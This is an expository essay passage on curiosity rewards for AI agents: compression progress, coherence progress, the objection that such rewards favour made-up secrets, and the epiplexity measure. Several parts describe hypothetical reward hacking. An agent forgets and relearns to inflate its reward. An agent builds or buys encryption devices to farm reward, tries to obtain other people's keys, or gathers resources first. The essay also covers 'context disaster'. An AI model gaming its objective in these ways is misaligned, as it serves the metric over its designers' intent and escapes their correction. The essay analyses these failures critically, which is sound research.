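The figure of 500 bits is based on the assumption that the agent's prior for a law halves with each extra bit in the law's description, as it does for the knowledge-seeking agents. Learning progress gives a far larger reward for the law, because it includes every observation the law helps to predict. But it leaves out the size of the model, so memorising the table still gives a larger reward than finding the law.

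Compression progress also reverses the result for the eclipses. An agent that records ten thousand dates at 8.5 bits each stores 85,000 bits. It can replace nearly all of those bits with a law and a few starting values if the dates are those of eclipses, but it can save nothing if the events are unrelated.

Particular facts can earn reward too, as long as they shorten the rest of the record. The sun's mass and a pebble's weight might each take 20 bits to write down, but the sun's mass helps predict the motion of every planet, while the pebble's weight usually predicts nothing else. An agent that inferred an asteroid impact 66 million years ago could use it to account for a buried crater in Mexico, a layer of iridium in rocks around the world and the sudden disappearance of many fossils.

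### Beauty, boredom and jokes

Schmidhuber bases a theory of beauty on the same quantities. The fewer bits an observer needs to encode something, given what they already know, the more beautiful it is to them. Interestingness is the first derivative of beauty, the rate at which beauty increases as the observer learns. If a drawing takes someone 1,000 bits to encode on Monday and 400 on Tuesday, because they have noticed that it consists entirely of circles, it has become more beautiful, and it was interesting while they were working this out. If it still takes 400 bits on Wednesday, it is just as beautiful but no longer interesting.

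An agent in a dark room soon predicts everything it sees, so it has nothing left to compress. In front of a screen of static, it can predict almost nothing and never improves. Schmidhuber calls both boring because the agent can no longer shorten its description of what it sees. He suggests that, for the same reason, people don't want to hear a song they have just heard ten times, or one so unfamiliar that it sounds like noise. What is boring depends on the listener. People who have studied the rules of Schoenberg's twelve-tone music tend to like it more, presumably because they can find patterns that others can't.

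On this theory, scientists, artists and comedians all look for unnoticed regularities. A physicist designs experiments whose results follow a simple new law. An artist combines familiar things, and a comedian combines familiar ideas, so that the whole is easier to describe than the parts taken separately. Schmidhuber distinguishes science from art by whether people can state the regularity they find. Physicists can write down the law of gravitation, but someone may enjoy a regularity in a painting without being able to put it into words.

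The theory fits science best. Scientists look for short laws that cover many observations, and Graziano and colleagues extend the idea to scientific concepts. Planetary scientists speak of craters rather than describing the position of every particle, because the word stands for a shape that recurs. The evidence from art and humour is mostly anecdotal. Schmidhuber recalls seeing himself grin in a mirror whenever he got better at juggling, and he proposes experiments to test whether people enjoy themselves most when their predictions are improving fastest. The theory would also have to explain why only some savings are funny, since a more efficient video format saves far more bits than any joke.

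### Coherence progress

A compressor can save bits either because it has become better or because the agent has found data that fit together. In 2011, Schaul, Pape and colleagues, in *Coherence Progress*, proposed measuring the second effect by itself. They use a fixed compressor that learns nothing from one use to the next, such as the common file-compression tool gzip. With L for compressed length, the similarity of two pieces of data is the number of bits saved by compressing them together:

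similarity(a, b) = L(a) + L(b) − L(a and b together)

If two articles take 10,000 bits each when compressed separately and 18,000 together, their similarity is 2,000 bits. The coherence of a record is the similarity between two parts of it, averaged over many ways of dividing it in two. Coherence progress is the increase in coherence when the agent adds an observation to the record. A page of random digits has nothing in common with the rest of the record, so it adds no coherence, and neither does a blank page.

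Schaul and colleagues tested the measure on Wikipedia articles about animals. They started with the article on humans and repeatedly added whichever article raised coherence most. The first choices were the articles on the chimpanzee, the hippopotamus, the jaguar and the leopard. The options also included an empty article and a randomly scrambled one, but neither was ever chosen. Repeating an old article never raised coherence more than adding a new animal did.

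Noise can produce a reward when it is repeated. Schaul and colleagues calculate the reward when every observation is the same random string of *n* bits. The first copy yields nothing, the second yields *n*/2 bits, and each later copy yields half as much as the one before. An agent that read our billion-bit disk twice would therefore earn a reward of 500 million bits on the second reading. Ordinary compression progress avoids this if the compressor already checks for earlier copies, because it can already encode a repeat in few bits. But a neural network that learns a random string gradually, over many viewings, does shorten its record of those viewings by memorising the string. The earlier result of zero for the random table therefore assumed either a single reading or a compressor that already recognises repetition.

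Graziano and colleagues simulated another difficulty. In one data set, which they compare to stones, the items shared about 80% of their information. Coherence progress started high, but there was little left to learn after about 15 items. In another, which they compare to planets, the items shared only about 10%. Progress became substantial only after about 20 items but then stayed comparatively high for a long time. An agent that always chose the largest immediate reward would start with the stones and might never collect enough planets to learn how they resemble one another.

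### Inflated progress and trivial patterns

An agent might also earn reward by forgetting what it has learned and learning it again. Suppose its average error falls from 20 bits per observation to 3, rises to 10 when it forgets something, and falls back to 3. If the agent loses 7 bits of reward for forgetting, its total reward is 17 bits, which matches its net improvement. If forgetting carries no penalty, the total is 24 bits, and the agent gains another 7 each time it repeats the cycle.

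*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) proves that an agent can't inflate its reward if the designer subtracts reward when the agent gets worse, and measures progress on a fixed distribution of test data that the agent can't choose, change or inspect. The rewards then add up to exactly the agent's improvement from beginning to end. When Mittal and Gupta instead measured progress on data the agent had selected, the total reward overstated its real improvement by a factor of about 40. The guarantee doesn't cover Schmidhuber's formula, which does subtract reward when the agent gets worse, but measures progress on the agent's own record, which the agent fills through its choices.

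Mittal and Gupta also trained a model on 24 families of grid puzzles with learnable rules and 8 families of pure noise. With their reward, 22% of the training went to noise, compared with 50% for a reward based on prediction error and the 25% that choosing families at random would give. Final accuracy was also only slightly higher than with random choice (38.7% against 37.6%). A reward of this kind also shares a problem with information gain, which is that the designer has to decide what belongs in the test data.

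Calculating exact progress takes a lot of computation, since the agent has to test its model again after every update. Some sequence models can pick up a new pattern from their input without changing their parameters, which might have avoided the repeated tests. But *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* proves that in general an agent can't calculate a standard reward for reductions in description length from such a model's predictions. It can in simpler settings, where the result of an action doesn't depend on the state the agent is in.

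Even genuine compression progress can be trivial. At Schmidhuber's rate of 100,000 bits per second, an agent would record about 8.6 billion bits of sensory input in a day. If a better encoding of its view of an office carpet shortened this record by 1%, the agent would save 86 million bits, about 500 times the reward for the law in our example. Compression progress favours patterns that cover a lot of recorded data, and a camera records a lot of data about whatever is in front of it.

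*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem for agents that choose their own tasks. Once an agent has ruled out everything it can't learn, countless uninteresting tasks remain, such as minor variations on tasks it has already learned. The paper proposes using language models to choose tasks, because they have absorbed human ideas of what is interesting. Herrmann and Schmidhuber reply that what teaches a person something new may not teach an AI anything, and that human judgment may be a poor guide in fields people have never explored.

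Mathematics has similar cases. *Compression is all you need* (2026) suggests compressibility as a measure of mathematical interest, and one of its scores is high for theorems with short statements and long proofs. As a counterexample, it gives a family of theorems with enormous scores that few people would find very interesting individually, because they are so alike. Human judgments of interest seem to involve several qualities. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) cites Quaresma and Graziani's survey of experts on geometric theorems, which found six: simplicity and clarity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, aesthetic value, and historical or pedagogical relevance. Compression might account for simplicity and perhaps some of the surprise, but it has no obvious connection with historical relevance.

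### Predicting the next advance

An agent can measure compression progress only after it has compressed the data, so it has to guess where it will make progress when deciding what to work on. Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask whether past progress helps predict future progress.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider an agent that has compressed its experience and then meets a new object. The object may be random relative to everything the agent knows, so the agent can only store it. It may be compressible by itself, like a long row of zeros, so the agent saves bits on the object but learns nothing about anything else. Or the agent may be able to compress the object and its existing knowledge better together than separately. The Rosetta Stone, which carries the same decree in Greek and in two Egyptian scripts, was valuable in this third way because it helped scholars read hieroglyphic texts they already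 had. Herrmann and Schmidhuber find the third case the most interesting, and real objects can be a mixture of all three.

As the agent keeps working on the combined data, their description length will stay level for a while, drop when the agent finds a regularity, and then level off again. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that the chance of another drop falls exponentially with the length of the current stall. They measure the stall in bits of model complexity, so each additional bit the agent explores without success roughly halves the chance. If the last drop came from a 50-bit model and the agent has now explored models of up to 60 bits, the chance of another drop is on the order of one in a thousand. The theorem does not specify a factor that can grow as a power of the length of the data, so it is informative only about long stalls.

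The proof works by counting strings. Suppose a string's shortest description has *k* bits, of which *m* describe its structure. The other *k* − *m* bits are random, so about 2 to the power of *k* − *m* strings have the same history of drops. Each extra bit of structure leaves one fewer random bit, which halves the number of strings. So only a small minority of the strings that match the agent's progress so far have a late discovery still to come.

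The progress an agent should expect depends on where the strings come from. If every string of a given length is equally likely, the next drop in description length will average only about 2 bits. If the strings are the outputs of randomly typed programs, drops are more common and much larger. With a gap of 100 bits between the current description length and the complexity explored so far, a further drop is about 99 times as likely as for random strings, and the expected progress is about 2,500 times as large. If slow programs are also much less likely than fast ones, the agent should expect almost no further progress, because any further discovery would need an extremely long computation.

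These results concern running times far beyond any physical computer. To convert bits of complexity into time, Herrmann and Schmidhuber use the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time that a program of a given length can run before halting. It eventually grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. They therefore also tested the idea on three simple systems, each of which can in principle perform any computation:

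| System | How it works | Programs tested |
|---|---|---|
| 2-tag systems | Repeatedly remove two letters from the front of a word and add letters to the end | about 120 million |
| Rule 110 | Updates each cell in a row according to its own state and its two neighbours' | about 34 million |
| Brainfuck | A programming language with only eight instructions | about 2.3 billion |

In each system, they ran every program up to a certain length for at most 100,000 steps. Different programs often produced the same output, and some of the shorter ones took longer to run. Comparing these programs showed how the shortest known description of an output got shorter as they allowed more time. In all three systems, the more steps had passed since the last improvement, the less progress remained on average. Allowing for a preference for fast programs made less difference than in the theory, especially for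 Rule 110, which has no programs that finish very quickly.

The tests support the general pattern, but the programs were tiny, and scientific problems may behave differently. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that biology, weather and climate contain regularities at many levels, so each discovery leads to further puzzles. For such data, a long history of progress might be a better guide than the date of the last advance.

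An agent that followed the simple rule would soon give up on inverting a hash, since it can try half of all the inputs without shortening its record. It might also give up on problems that deserve more patience. Astronomers knew from 1859 that Newton's theory didn't fully explain Mercury's orbit, and Einstein found the explanation only in 1915. In the theorem, however, stalling depends on effort rather than years, so a problem that nobody has worked on for decades has not stalled.

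### How compression progress fares on the three tests

Compression progress almost by definition meets the test of explaining much with little. The agent earns reward for explaining a large record with a short model and loses reward for every bit it adds to the model. Some philosophers define understanding in much the same way.

The reward depends only on data the agent already has, so it doesn't directly test whether the agent can handle new cases. Schmidhuber assumes that a short explanation of the past will usually help predict the future. Counting the length of the model makes this more plausible, since a random table would have less than a 1 in 2^169,500 chance of allowing savings of 169,500 bits. The agent can therefore be practically certain that its law describes a real regularity in the record, but not that the regularity holds elsewhere. The rover's daily temperature curve could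 save millions of bits on one planet and be useless on the next. Mittal and Gupta's reward tests new cases more directly, at least when the test data include examples the agent hasn't seen.

What-if questions are the hardest test for this drive. If the record contains only the path of one planet, an ellipse compresses it about as well as Newton's law does, so the agent has no reason to look for the force behind the path. A more varied record helps because Newton's law also covers falling apples, the tides and the small pulls of the planets on one another. An agent that had recorded all of these would save many more bits with the law than with separate curves.

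Variety isn't always enough to separate cause from effect. A falling barometer often precedes a storm, and an agent can use this to shorten its weather records without knowing whether the barometer causes the storm. To find out, it could push the needle down and see whether a storm follows. Schmidhuber's agent chooses its own actions, so it could do this experiment, but the reward would be very small. A handful of failed attempts to make a storm takes up only a few bits of the record, so explaining them can't save more than that.

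## The objection that compression progress rewards made-up secrets

Schmidhuber presented compression progress on 3 October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a New York conference about AI that might surpass human intelligence. A reporter covering the talk live for The New Atlantis (2009) found the idea thought-provoking but doubted that it captured more than one part of intelligence, arguing that nobody admires a Jackson Pollock painting for the simple equations that may lie behind it. The science blogger Razib Khan wrote in *Singularity Summit 2009* that the talk was probably his favourite.

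The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in *Unforeseen maximum* that Schmidhuber proposed gains in compression as the best and most moral utility function for an AI. A utility function scores outcomes, and an AI with one chooses the actions it expects to lead to the highest score. Schmidhuber expected this AI to do science and make art. In the question period, Yudkowsky suggested that it would instead build a device that makes up a random secret key, uses the key to encrypt a very regular stream of ones and zeros, and then reveals the key to the AI.

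Neither The New Atlantis nor Khan mentions this exchange, so the details come from Yudkowsky. He retold the story in a Stanford lecture, abridged in *AI Alignment* (2016) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked. His two accounts describe the same device, but they may exaggerate how far Schmidhuber wanted compression to be an AI's only goal. The New Atlantis describes a talk about how human minds work, and the agents in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) can also have external rewards. The objection still applies to those agents, because their curiosity would draw them to the device whenever they had time left from their other goals.

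### A billion encrypted zeros

Suppose the device encrypts a billion zeros with a modern cipher and a 256-bit key. The output looks like a billion coin tosses, so the agent can't compress it and has to store all billion bits.

Then the device displays the key. The agent can now replace the stream with "a billion zeros, encrypted with this key". If its compressor already contains the cipher, it needs 256 bits for the key, about 30 for the number of zeros and a few for the instruction, or about 300 in total. The compression progress is

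1,000,000,000 − 300 = 999,999,700 bits

This is about 5,900 times the reward for the law in our earlier example. An ordinary laptop can encrypt a billion bits in less than a second, so the agent can do this again with new keys about as fast as it can take in the output.

Hardly anything could earn more reward for compression progress than a made-up secret. A good compressor never uses much more than one bit to store each bit of data, so it can't save much more than that either. It earns the full reward only when data look completely random at first and later turn out to be almost completely regular. Natural data seldom do both. For example, someone can partly predict the positions of the planets without knowing the law of gravitation, and knowing it doesn't remove all measurement error.

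Information gain gives a much smaller reward if the agent knows that the stream consists of zeros and which cipher the device uses. The agent is then uncertain only about the key, so it can gain at most 256 bits, however long the stream is. An agent with separate beliefs about every bit of the stream would gain a billion bits, as with the disk of random digits, but from reading the stream rather than from learning the key. Compression progress rewards the agent for the encrypted zeros, though not for the disk.

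The device also exposes a weakness in one of our tests of understanding, whether an agent can explain much with little. An agent with the key passes this test because it can generate a billion bits from about 300. But the key doesn't help with the next stream, which has a different key. It also doesn't help with what-if questions, because an agent that knows the cipher could already work out what any given key would produce.

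The device doesn't have to reveal the key if the agent can find it by searching. A comment below the essay *General purpose intelligence* describes a version with weak keys for AES, a widely used cipher. The first few bits of each key are random and the rest are zeros, and each key generates a few terabytes of data. With 40 random bits, a processor that tests a billion keys per second needs at most 18 minutes to find the key, the same as for the earlier hash puzzle. Finding the key to two terabytes saves about 16 trillion bits, compared with about 200 for inverting the hash, because the agent can regenerate all of the data from the key. The commenter was attacking Schmidhuber's theory of beauty, which implies that this game should be delightful no matter how many times it is repeated.

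### Why the trick needs a limited agent

Even before the device reveals its 256-bit key, the agent could describe the stream briefly as "a billion zeros, encrypted with the key whose output begins with the following 300 bits". Almost certainly only one key produces those bits. But to recover the stream from this description, the agent would have to try one key after another. At a billion billion keys per second, the search would take more than 10⁵¹ years on average.

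An agent with unlimited computing power could use the short description anyway. It would already have compressed the stream to about 340 bits, so learning the key would save it only about 40 more. Steve Rayhawk described a similar case in 2009, and Looks makes this argument about it. A random seed of *n* bits generates 2ⁿ pseudorandom bits, so an agent that learns the seed can shrink its record of them from about 2ⁿ bits to about *n*. A longer seed can make the reward arbitrarily large, but only for an agent that can't search through all the seeds.

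Schmidhuber sometimes adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. In theory, this would nearly eliminate the reward for our billion zeros. The search for the key takes about 2²⁶⁴ steps, which adds 264 bits to the short description and brings it to about 600. With the key, the total is about 330, so the reward is only about 270 bits. Looks estimates an even smaller reward, no more than the logarithm of the key's length, but that leaves out the part of the stream that the program must store to recognise the right key.

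The device could get around this charge by using longer keys. Suppose a key of half a billion bits generates a stream of a billion bits, and nothing works faster than trying every key. Without the key, the short description counts as a billion bits, half for the stored part of the stream and half for the search, so it is no better than storing the whole stream. Receiving the key halves the total, and the agent earns half a billion bits.

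A more basic difficulty is that no real agent could search 2²⁵⁶ keys, however lightly its formula penalizes the search. As Looks points out, Schmidhuber designed the drive for agents with limited computing power. An agent without that limit would lose most of its curiosity, because it would find the law of gravitation as soon as its record contained enough data and could never make progress by thinking longer about old observations. Limited agents can make such progress, which is also why a revealed key can bring them so much reward. An alternative might be to measure only the structure a limited observer can extract, as a newer proposal called epiplexity aims to do.

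### Weights and impatience

Looks suggests weighting the data by importance, so that an agent is rewarded for compressing books or pictures of faces but not pseudorandom sequences. But the device could encrypt a book instead of zeros. If the weights depend on how data look when they arrive, the agent gets no reward for the encrypted book, but it also gets none for a real coded letter. If they depend on what the data turn out to contain, the device can encrypt the same book under a thousand keys, and the agent is rewarded for a thousand copies. A designer could choose not to reward copies, but the weights would then largely determine what is worth learning.

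Looks also argues that compression progress leaves out impatience, an important feature of human pleasure. In standard theory, a reward *r* that is *t* days away is now worth *r*γᵗ, where γ is a fixed number below 1. People and many animals behave more as if it were worth *r*/(1 + *t*), which psychologists call hyperbolic discounting. This can reverse a preference as the rewards come closer. Suppose someone can have 10 units of pleasure tomorrow or 15 in three days. The values are 10/2 = 5 and 15/4 = 3.75, so they take the smaller reward. Ten days earlier, the values were 10/12 ≈ 0.83 and 15/14 ≈ 1.07, so they would have chosen the larger one.

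Someone may therefore plan to study a painting slowly, then spoil the experience by going straight for the easiest pleasures. Looks proposes that people prefer experiences that set the pace for them, such as a film in a cinema, where nobody in the audience can skip to the end. But an agent with the same preference could still use the device if it revealed its keys slowly.

### Puzzles the agent sets itself

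Perhaps the agent shouldn't earn reward from puzzles it creates. In Yudkowsky's version, the device chooses the key, so the agent doesn't know the answer in advance, but the agent built the device. A designer could withhold reward for any data the agent causes.

That rule would also exclude experiments, since a physicist who builds a particle accelerator causes the data it produces. Schmidhuber wants agents to set themselves puzzles. He defines curiosity as a desire to create or discover regular data, and in the emailed interview *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he describes machines that create and solve their own problems to learn how the world works.

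A narrower rule would withhold reward only when the agent caused the regularity. It would allow reward for discoveries made with the accelerator, because physicists don't choose the laws that particles obey, but not for the original device, because the agent decided that the device should encrypt zeros.

Two agents could get around this too by building devices for each other, or one agent could pay people to send it encrypted zeros. It might also try to obtain other people's keys, since much internet traffic is already encrypted. The designer could extend the rule to every regularity that a person or machine deliberately created, but then the agent would get no reward for learning a language or deciphering hieroglyphs.

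### Control over the input

The problem might instead lie in how the agent is separated from its world. The formula scores a stream of observations that the agent has learned to control. This resembles wireheading, in which an agent takes over its own reward signal. One commenter in the *General purpose intelligence* thread suggests that wireheading is an unsolved problem for everybody, so Schmidhuber may not have to answer objections based on it. A reply points out that the game with the keys isn't wireheading.

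The reply seems right. A wireheading agent makes its reward signal misleading, whereas here the record really has become shorter. Rewarding the agent for compressing a description of the whole world instead of its own observations would not help either. The device could print encrypted zeros on paper and fill warehouses with them, and every revealed key would shorten the description of the world.

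Measuring progress on data the agent can't influence, such as the fixed test data that Mittal and Gupta propose, does work. A key that the device made up last night doesn't help to compress data the designer collected last year. The device could succeed only if its output got into the test data. But the agent also earns nothing for a discovery that doesn't help to compress the test data.

Another commenter in the thread doubts that pseudorandom data are as interesting as short mathematical descriptions of complex things. The commenter's example is Chaitin's omega, the probability that a randomly typed program will halt. The first few thousand bits of omega would in principle settle many mathematical questions, so people might well want to collect them. But using those bits takes far more time than any physical computer has. To a limited agent they look random and help it compress almost nothing,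 so the device would still give it much more reward.

### Worth something without being worth maximising

Someone could accept everything Yudkowsky said about the device and still think compression has value. Finding regularities could be one good thing among many, worth pursuing but not at the expense of everything else.

This changes how much time an agent spends on compression, but not what it does in that time. An agent that also cared about people's health might devote one hour a day to its curiosity. It would still spend that hour with the device, because no other activity earns as many bits.

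A cap on the reward doesn't help much either. If only the first 200,000 bits of progress counted each day, the device could supply them in a fraction of a second, and the agent would have no reason to be curious until the next day. A cap does keep the agent from filling warehouses with encrypted zeros. Yudkowsky discusses a broader version of this idea, mild optimization, in which an AI doesn't try to maximize its score. He warns that this isn't enough by itself, because an action that scores adequately may still be bad.

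### Correcting the reward

A designer could subtract the size of new data from the agent's reward when they arrive. The encrypted stream would then lower the reward by a billion bits, and compressing the stream with the key would restore all but about 300, leaving a small loss. But the same rule would discourage science. The ten thousand observations in our earlier example take 200,000 bits to record, and the law saves 169,500 of them, so the agent would lose 30,500 bits and would score higher if it sat in a dark room and observed nothing.

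The designer could also reduce the agent's reward by the progress it expected. An agent that has built the device knows that the key is coming, so it expects to save almost a billion bits and earns nothing for saving them. If the device reveals the key only half the time, the agent expects to save half a billion bits, so it gains half a billion when the key appears and loses as much when it doesn't, which averages to zero. But if the agent's expectations are accurate, its average reward for science is also zero.

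| Reward in bits | Discovering the law | Encrypted zeros | Dark room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression progress | 169,500 | 999,999,700 | 0 |
| Compression progress, with a charge for new data | −30,500 | −300 | 0 |
| Compression progress minus expected progress | 0 on average | 0 on average | 0 |

The designer might try to restore the motive for science by rewarding pleasant surprises without punishing disappointments. The device that reveals its key half the time would then yield an average reward of 250 million bits per stream.

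### Schmidhuber's later work

Schmidhuber knew about the objection by 2010, when Looks thanked both him and Rayhawk for discussing it. He doesn't seem to have published a direct reply. In the emailed interview, he says attempts to ensure all AIs are friendly seem doomed, and that the survivors will decide in hindsight which values were good. On this view, more practical agents might outcompete those obsessed with encrypted zeros. But an agent could gather resources and secure its position first, then run the device for as long as it liked.

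In recent work, Herrmann and Schmidhuber address a related worry. They predict an agent's future progress from the pattern of its past progress, which they acknowledge seems to ignore what the data are about. They answer that an experienced agent learns which kinds of data tend to yield progress with further work. For instance, it might learn to expect little progress from a noisy recording and steady progress from a mathematical proof.

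Experience would make the device more attractive, because after a few rounds the agent would know that each stream becomes almost perfectly compressible once the key appears. In *Position*, slides for a 2026 conference, Schmidhuber and Herrmann define interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect if it keeps engaging with something. By that definition, an encrypted stream whose key is about to appear is very interesting.

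The proof that progress becomes less likely after a long stall doesn't rule this out. The lower odds might discourage the agent from searching for the key, but a revealed key is a new object. Like the Rosetta Stone, it makes possible a shorter description of data the agent already has. But scholars learned new things from the hieroglyphic texts, while the agent only recovers a billion zeros it already knew about.

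### Maxima that nobody thought of

Yudkowsky uses the exchange to illustrate a general problem, which he calls an unforeseen maximum. A designer thinks of several things an AI might do and finds a formula that gives the highest score to the best of them. Schmidhuber, for example, considered science and art. But the AI chooses from a much larger set of options, and one the designer never considered may score far higher while being worth much less. Yudkowsky suspects that people overlook options like the device because they search for attractive, normal plans.

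MIRI gives the example of programmers who build an AI to produce smiles. While the AI is weak, it can do this only by making people happy. A much more powerful version might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces, since a smaller face needs less material. The best-scoring option tends to be this extreme because the formula leaves out most of what the programmers cared about.

Yudkowsky also predicts that forbidding a bad option often leads an AI to a similar one that the ban doesn't cover. The variations on the device follow this pattern. When the designer refuses to reward encrypted zeros, the device encrypts books instead, and when the agent can't use its own device, it uses someone else's.

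Early tests may not reveal the problem. A rover that can only drive and take measurements cannot build an encryption device, so studying the weather may be its best way to compress its record. Its designers could watch it do so for years and conclude that compression progress leads to science. Yudkowsky uses the term "context disaster" for the failure that follows, in which an AI that behaved well with few options behaves badly once it has more.

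## Measuring structure for an observer with limited computing power

Encrypted zeros produce so much compression progress because they look random until the agent gets the key. A drive that rewarded only the structure an agent can extract from data might avoid both the encryption device and the disk of random digits. To build such a drive, a designer needs a measure that separates structure from randomness.

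### Two older measures

One candidate is sophistication, an idea that goes back to the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. It splits a string's shortest description into two parts. The first part describes a set of strings that share a pattern, and the second picks out one string from that set. Sophistication is the length of the first part. Suppose every second bit of a million-bit string is zero and the rest are random. Describing the set takes a few dozen bits, which is the string's sophistication, and picking out the string takes 500,000. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) explains that a completely random string has high complexity but low sophistication, because it has no pattern to describe.

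*Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) reports that a string's sophistication is essentially the same whether we describe its pattern as a set, a probability distribution or a program. But *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) shows that for some strings, sophistication changes a great deal when we slightly change how much longer the two-part description may be than the shortest description.

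No program can compute sophistication in general. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, note that even approximating it takes two linked searches, one for the best set and one for the shortest way to specify the string within it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, note that nobody can identify a particular string as highly sophisticated. Gregory Chaitin proved that every formal system of mathematics has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, above which it can't prove that any particular string is complex. The same limit applies to proofs of sophistication, and it is far below the terabytes that the largest AI models store.

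Logical depth, which Charles Bennett proposed in 1988, measures how long a nearly shortest program takes to produce a string. A row of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is shallow too, because its shortest program just prints a stored copy of it. A deep string has a short program that takes a long time to produce it.

Logical depth measures the computation needed to produce something, regardless of its purpose. Suppose we list the smallest number whose hash with each label from 1 to 1,000 begins with 40 zero bits. Writing out the list takes about 40,000 bits. A much shorter program can find all the entries by trial and error, but it needs about 10¹⁵ hashes. If the hash function is sound, the list is deep, so a drive for logical depth would reward the agent for making it, even though the agent would learn no more from it than from any other collection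 of inverted hashes.

The two measures are closely related, because the busy beaver function that Herrmann and Schmidhuber use also converts sophistication into logical depth. No physical computer could therefore find the structure in a highly sophisticated string.

Both measures also assume an observer with unlimited computing power. To such an observer, a billion encrypted zeros are simple even without the key. Finzi and colleagues prove that putting a time limit on the programs does not solve this problem for sophistication. With a time limit, the pattern part of the description can be a general-purpose program that runs any other program and stops when the time is up. Everything specific to the string then goes into the second part, so every string has a tiny sophistication. The original definition prevents this by requiring the pattern part to halt on every input. A general-purpose program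 normally doesn't meet that requirement, but a timer makes it halt.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues solve this problem by starting from probabilities. Their observer looks for a program P that gives a probability to every possible data set. Within a time limit T, the program must be able to calculate the probability of any data set it receives and also to generate samples of its own. The best program is the one that minimises

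length of P + average of log₂ [1 ÷ P(data)]

The first term, epiplexity, is the amount of structure the observer can extract. The second, time-bounded entropy, is the amount of information that still looks random to it. Both depend on the time limit, so the same data may hold different amounts of structure for different observers.

In our earlier example, an agent could record ten thousand observations using a 500-bit law and 3 bits for the error in each observation. If no other program does better, the data have an epiplexity of 500 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 30,000 bits. For ten thousand random 20-bit numbers, the best program just assigns every number the same probability, so the epiplexity is a few bits and the time-bounded entropy is 200,000 bits.

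The requirement to calculate probabilities is crucial for pseudorandom data. A program can easily generate such data by encrypting zeros under a random key. But to calculate the probability of a given stream, it would have to determine whether any key produces that stream, and it doesn't have time to search the keys.

Finzi and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Suppose a generator stretches a random key into *n* pseudorandom bits, and let ε be the largest advantage that any feasible test has in telling the output from coin tosses. For observers whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the data,

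n − 2 − nε < time-bounded entropy ≤ n + c

epiplexity ≤ c + nε

where *c* is a constant. For a sound generator, nε is negligible, so almost all of the information counts as random and almost none as structure.

The proof shows that a model good at predicting the generator's outputs could be used to break the generator. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most one *n*-bit string in a thousand can have a probability 1,000 times higher than under pure chance. If the generator's outputs fell among those strings more often than coin tosses do, the model could be used to tell the two apart, which the generator's security rules out. Any feasible model therefore needs nearly *n* bits on average to encode an output, at most a bit or two fewer. A program that treats all strings as equally likely needs *n* bits to encode the string, plus a constant for the program itself, so the program with the smallest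 total can't be much longer than that constant.

The theorem means that an agent no longer gets a reward for learning made-up secrets. Before the device reveals its key, a billion encrypted zeros have nearly a billion bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Afterwards, a short program can predict every bit by encrypting zeros with that key. Learning the key therefore removes the entropy without giving the agent any more structure.

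| Reward in bits | Learning the law | Memorising the random table | Receiving the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 500 | 200,000 | 256 |
| Compression progress | 169,500 | 0 | 999,999,700 |
| Epiplexity | 500 | about 0 | about 0 |

The last column assumes that the designer treats the whole device as the source of the data, with a new random key each time. If the source is one particular stream, the best program contains that stream's key, so the epiplexity is about 300 bits. The definition limits how long the program may run, but not how hard it is to find. An agent that scored each stream separately could therefore collect a few hundred bits of epiplexity from a stream not much longer than the key, then do the same with a new stream.

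A second theorem shows that epiplexity can count an arbitrary key as structure. Finzi and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist (functions that are infeasible to reverse, such as a sound hash), the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. The proof uses an example in which each random input is paired with a version scrambled under one fixed key. A program can predict the scrambled versions by learning and storing the key, which is an arbitrary string.

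### Reading structure from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and measure how much they learn. A network's loss on an example is the number of bits it needs to encode the example. The simpler of their two methods, prequential coding, compares each example's loss when the network first meets it with its loss under the finished network:

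estimated epiplexity = sum over examples of (first loss − final loss)

This is the area between the loss curve and its final level. Suppose the loss falls steadily from 10 bits to 4 over a thousand examples and then stays there. The area is ½ × 1,000 × 6, or 3,000 bits. If the loss never falls, as with fresh noise, the area is zero. If the pattern is trivial and the loss falls steadily from 10 bits to zero over ten examples, the area is only 50 bits.

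The other method, requential coding, trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network and adds up how far their predictions differ at each step. It has a firmer mathematical basis but takes 2 to 10 times as long. The simpler method usually gives estimates several times larger, though the two rank data sets in mostly the same order.

Either method would be awkward to use as an intrinsic reward. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither naturally provides a signal that takes little compute to calculate for each batch of data and that a network could learn to increase directly. A reinforcement learning agent can use a reward of any form, but it would still have to train networks to find out how much there was to learn from a new subject.

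The loss curve can also count memorised detail as structure. For example, a network might be trained on a directory of 1,000 names, each with a random 20-bit phone number, with the entries shown repeatedly in random order. Its loss on each number is about 20 bits the first time and almost zero once it has memorised the number. The area under the curve is therefore at least 20,000 bits, although there is nothing to understand. The formal definition can avoid counting these bits as structure, because a short program can treat each number as random when it first appears and copy it afterwards. An agent that relied on the loss curve would again be rewarded for memorising fixed noise.

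### Three cellular automata

Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on elementary cellular automata, the family of systems that includes Rule 110. Each cell is either 0 or 1, and a rule sets its next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The researchers trained transformers to predict what a row of 64 cells becomes after 48 steps.

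| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The pattern slides sideways | Low | Low |
| 30 | The pattern becomes chaotic | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Small moving patterns form and collide | Medium | High |

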